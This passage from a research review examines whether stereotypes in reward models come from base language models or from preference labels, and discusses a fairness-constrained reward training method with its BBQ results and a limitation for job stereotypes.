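Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had noticed that reward models built on Meta's Llama tended to give high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma preferred words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The underlying language models, including the base versions, had the same leanings. They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference labels and settings for both.

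With about 77,000 labelled pairs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In separate runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. That many pairs did not close the gap between either model and one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team used a training method that preserves more of the original language model.

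The experiment was about values, not jobs, so it doesn't show where the stereotypes about gender and professions came from. It does show that two developers can use identical labels and get reward models with different leanings. A developer could therefore use balanced labels and still get a skewed reward model.

Two of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's results point to the base model as a source of the stereotypes. First, the link between benchmark rank and avoiding stereotypes about race and religion disappeared when they compared only models built on the same family of base model. Second, models trained directly on preference labels mostly showed little bias on gender or professions. Such a model usually scores a response by how much preference training raised its probability, which subtracts whatever the starting model already preferred. If the labels were the main source of the stereotypes, the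 stereotypes should still appear after that subtraction. The second result is only a hint, because many of these models were weaker than the dedicated reward models and were trained on different labels.

On the other hand, the planted-bias experiments show that labels can skew a reward model. Researchers could measure how much existing labels contribute by scoring the same pairs with a language model before and after they turn it into a reward model.

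### Who writes preference labels

Examining the labels and the people who wrote them would also help, but developers disclose little about either. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documents on six families of language models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Developers usually explained how labellers compared responses, but said much less about how they chose and trained the labellers, or how the labellers' backgrounds might affect the results. In recent documents, they disclose even less about human labelling. PRISM, a public collection of preferences grouped by social and demographic traits, is one exception.

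Chalkidis found that developers increasingly use labels and examples written by AI models. Among the reward models in the stereotype tests, InternLM2 was trained on a mixture of human and AI data, and INF-ORM's developers had GPT-4o rate how much better each preferred response was. AI judges have their own biases. In the job-advice experiment, their unaltered labels slightly favoured stereotyped jobs.

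A search found no study that directly measured occupational stereotypes in human preference labels for language models. Among the closest work, *Value Imprint* (2024) classified the human values expressed in 6,501 examples from Anthropic's public preference data but did not look for job stereotypes. Thaler and colleagues counted words referring to each sex in the responses in an Olmo model's preference data, but these counts don't show whether labellers preferred a female nurse to a male one.

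The missing study would not be difficult to run. Researchers could search public preference data for pairs in which the responses give the same job to people of different sexes, as Cai and colleagues did for images of everyday actions. They could then check whether labellers chose the response with the woman more often for occupations that employ more women. Such pairs may be rare, and the responses would differ in other ways too. Writing pairs that differ only in the worker's sex and showing them to new labellers would be a cleaner test.

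### Adding fairness to reward training

Developers don't have to know where a leaning came from to try to reduce it. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add a fairness requirement to the training of the reward model. In simplified form, training looks for the lowest value of

error in predicting the labels + λ × (gap between groups − allowed gap)

For each labelled pair, the reward model gives a probability that the labeller's choice is better. The simplest version of the method averages this probability within each demographic group and compares the averages. If the gap exceeds the limit, the method raises λ, which increases the penalty on the gap, and trains the model again. A second version compares the groups separately on pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks incorrectly. A third compares only people who share some trait that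 may legitimately affect the answer, such as age in an educational setting.

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, starting from three small language models, and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some BBQ questions don't contain enough information to choose anyone, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The table gives the bias score on those questions, where 0 means no leaning towards stereotypes.

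| Starting model | Original language model | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in every case, and accuracy on the same questions fell by at most about one percentage point. But the table compares the new reward models with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same labels without the fairness requirement. Ordinary reward training might have reduced bias too. Choi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a fairer reward produces a language model at least as fair as an ordinary reward would, apart from a small error.

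A better comparison used US census data to predict whether somebody had a job. The gap between groups was 3.7 percentage points with an ordinary model and 0.7 with the first version, with no loss of accuracy, though the margins of error were wide. This was a standard prediction task and did not test a language model's responses.

The method has a more basic weakness with job stereotypes, because it equalises how well the reward model agrees with the labels across groups. Suppose labellers always prefer Sarah to become a dental hygienist and Michael an electrician. A reward model that gives the labellers' choice a 90% probability in both cases has no gap between the groups, so it meets the requirement while reproducing the stereotype in full. The other two versions use the same probability and would miss it too. To catch this stereotype, the requirement would have to subtract the reward for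 electrician from the reward for dental hygienist, and compare the result for Sarah with the result for Michael.
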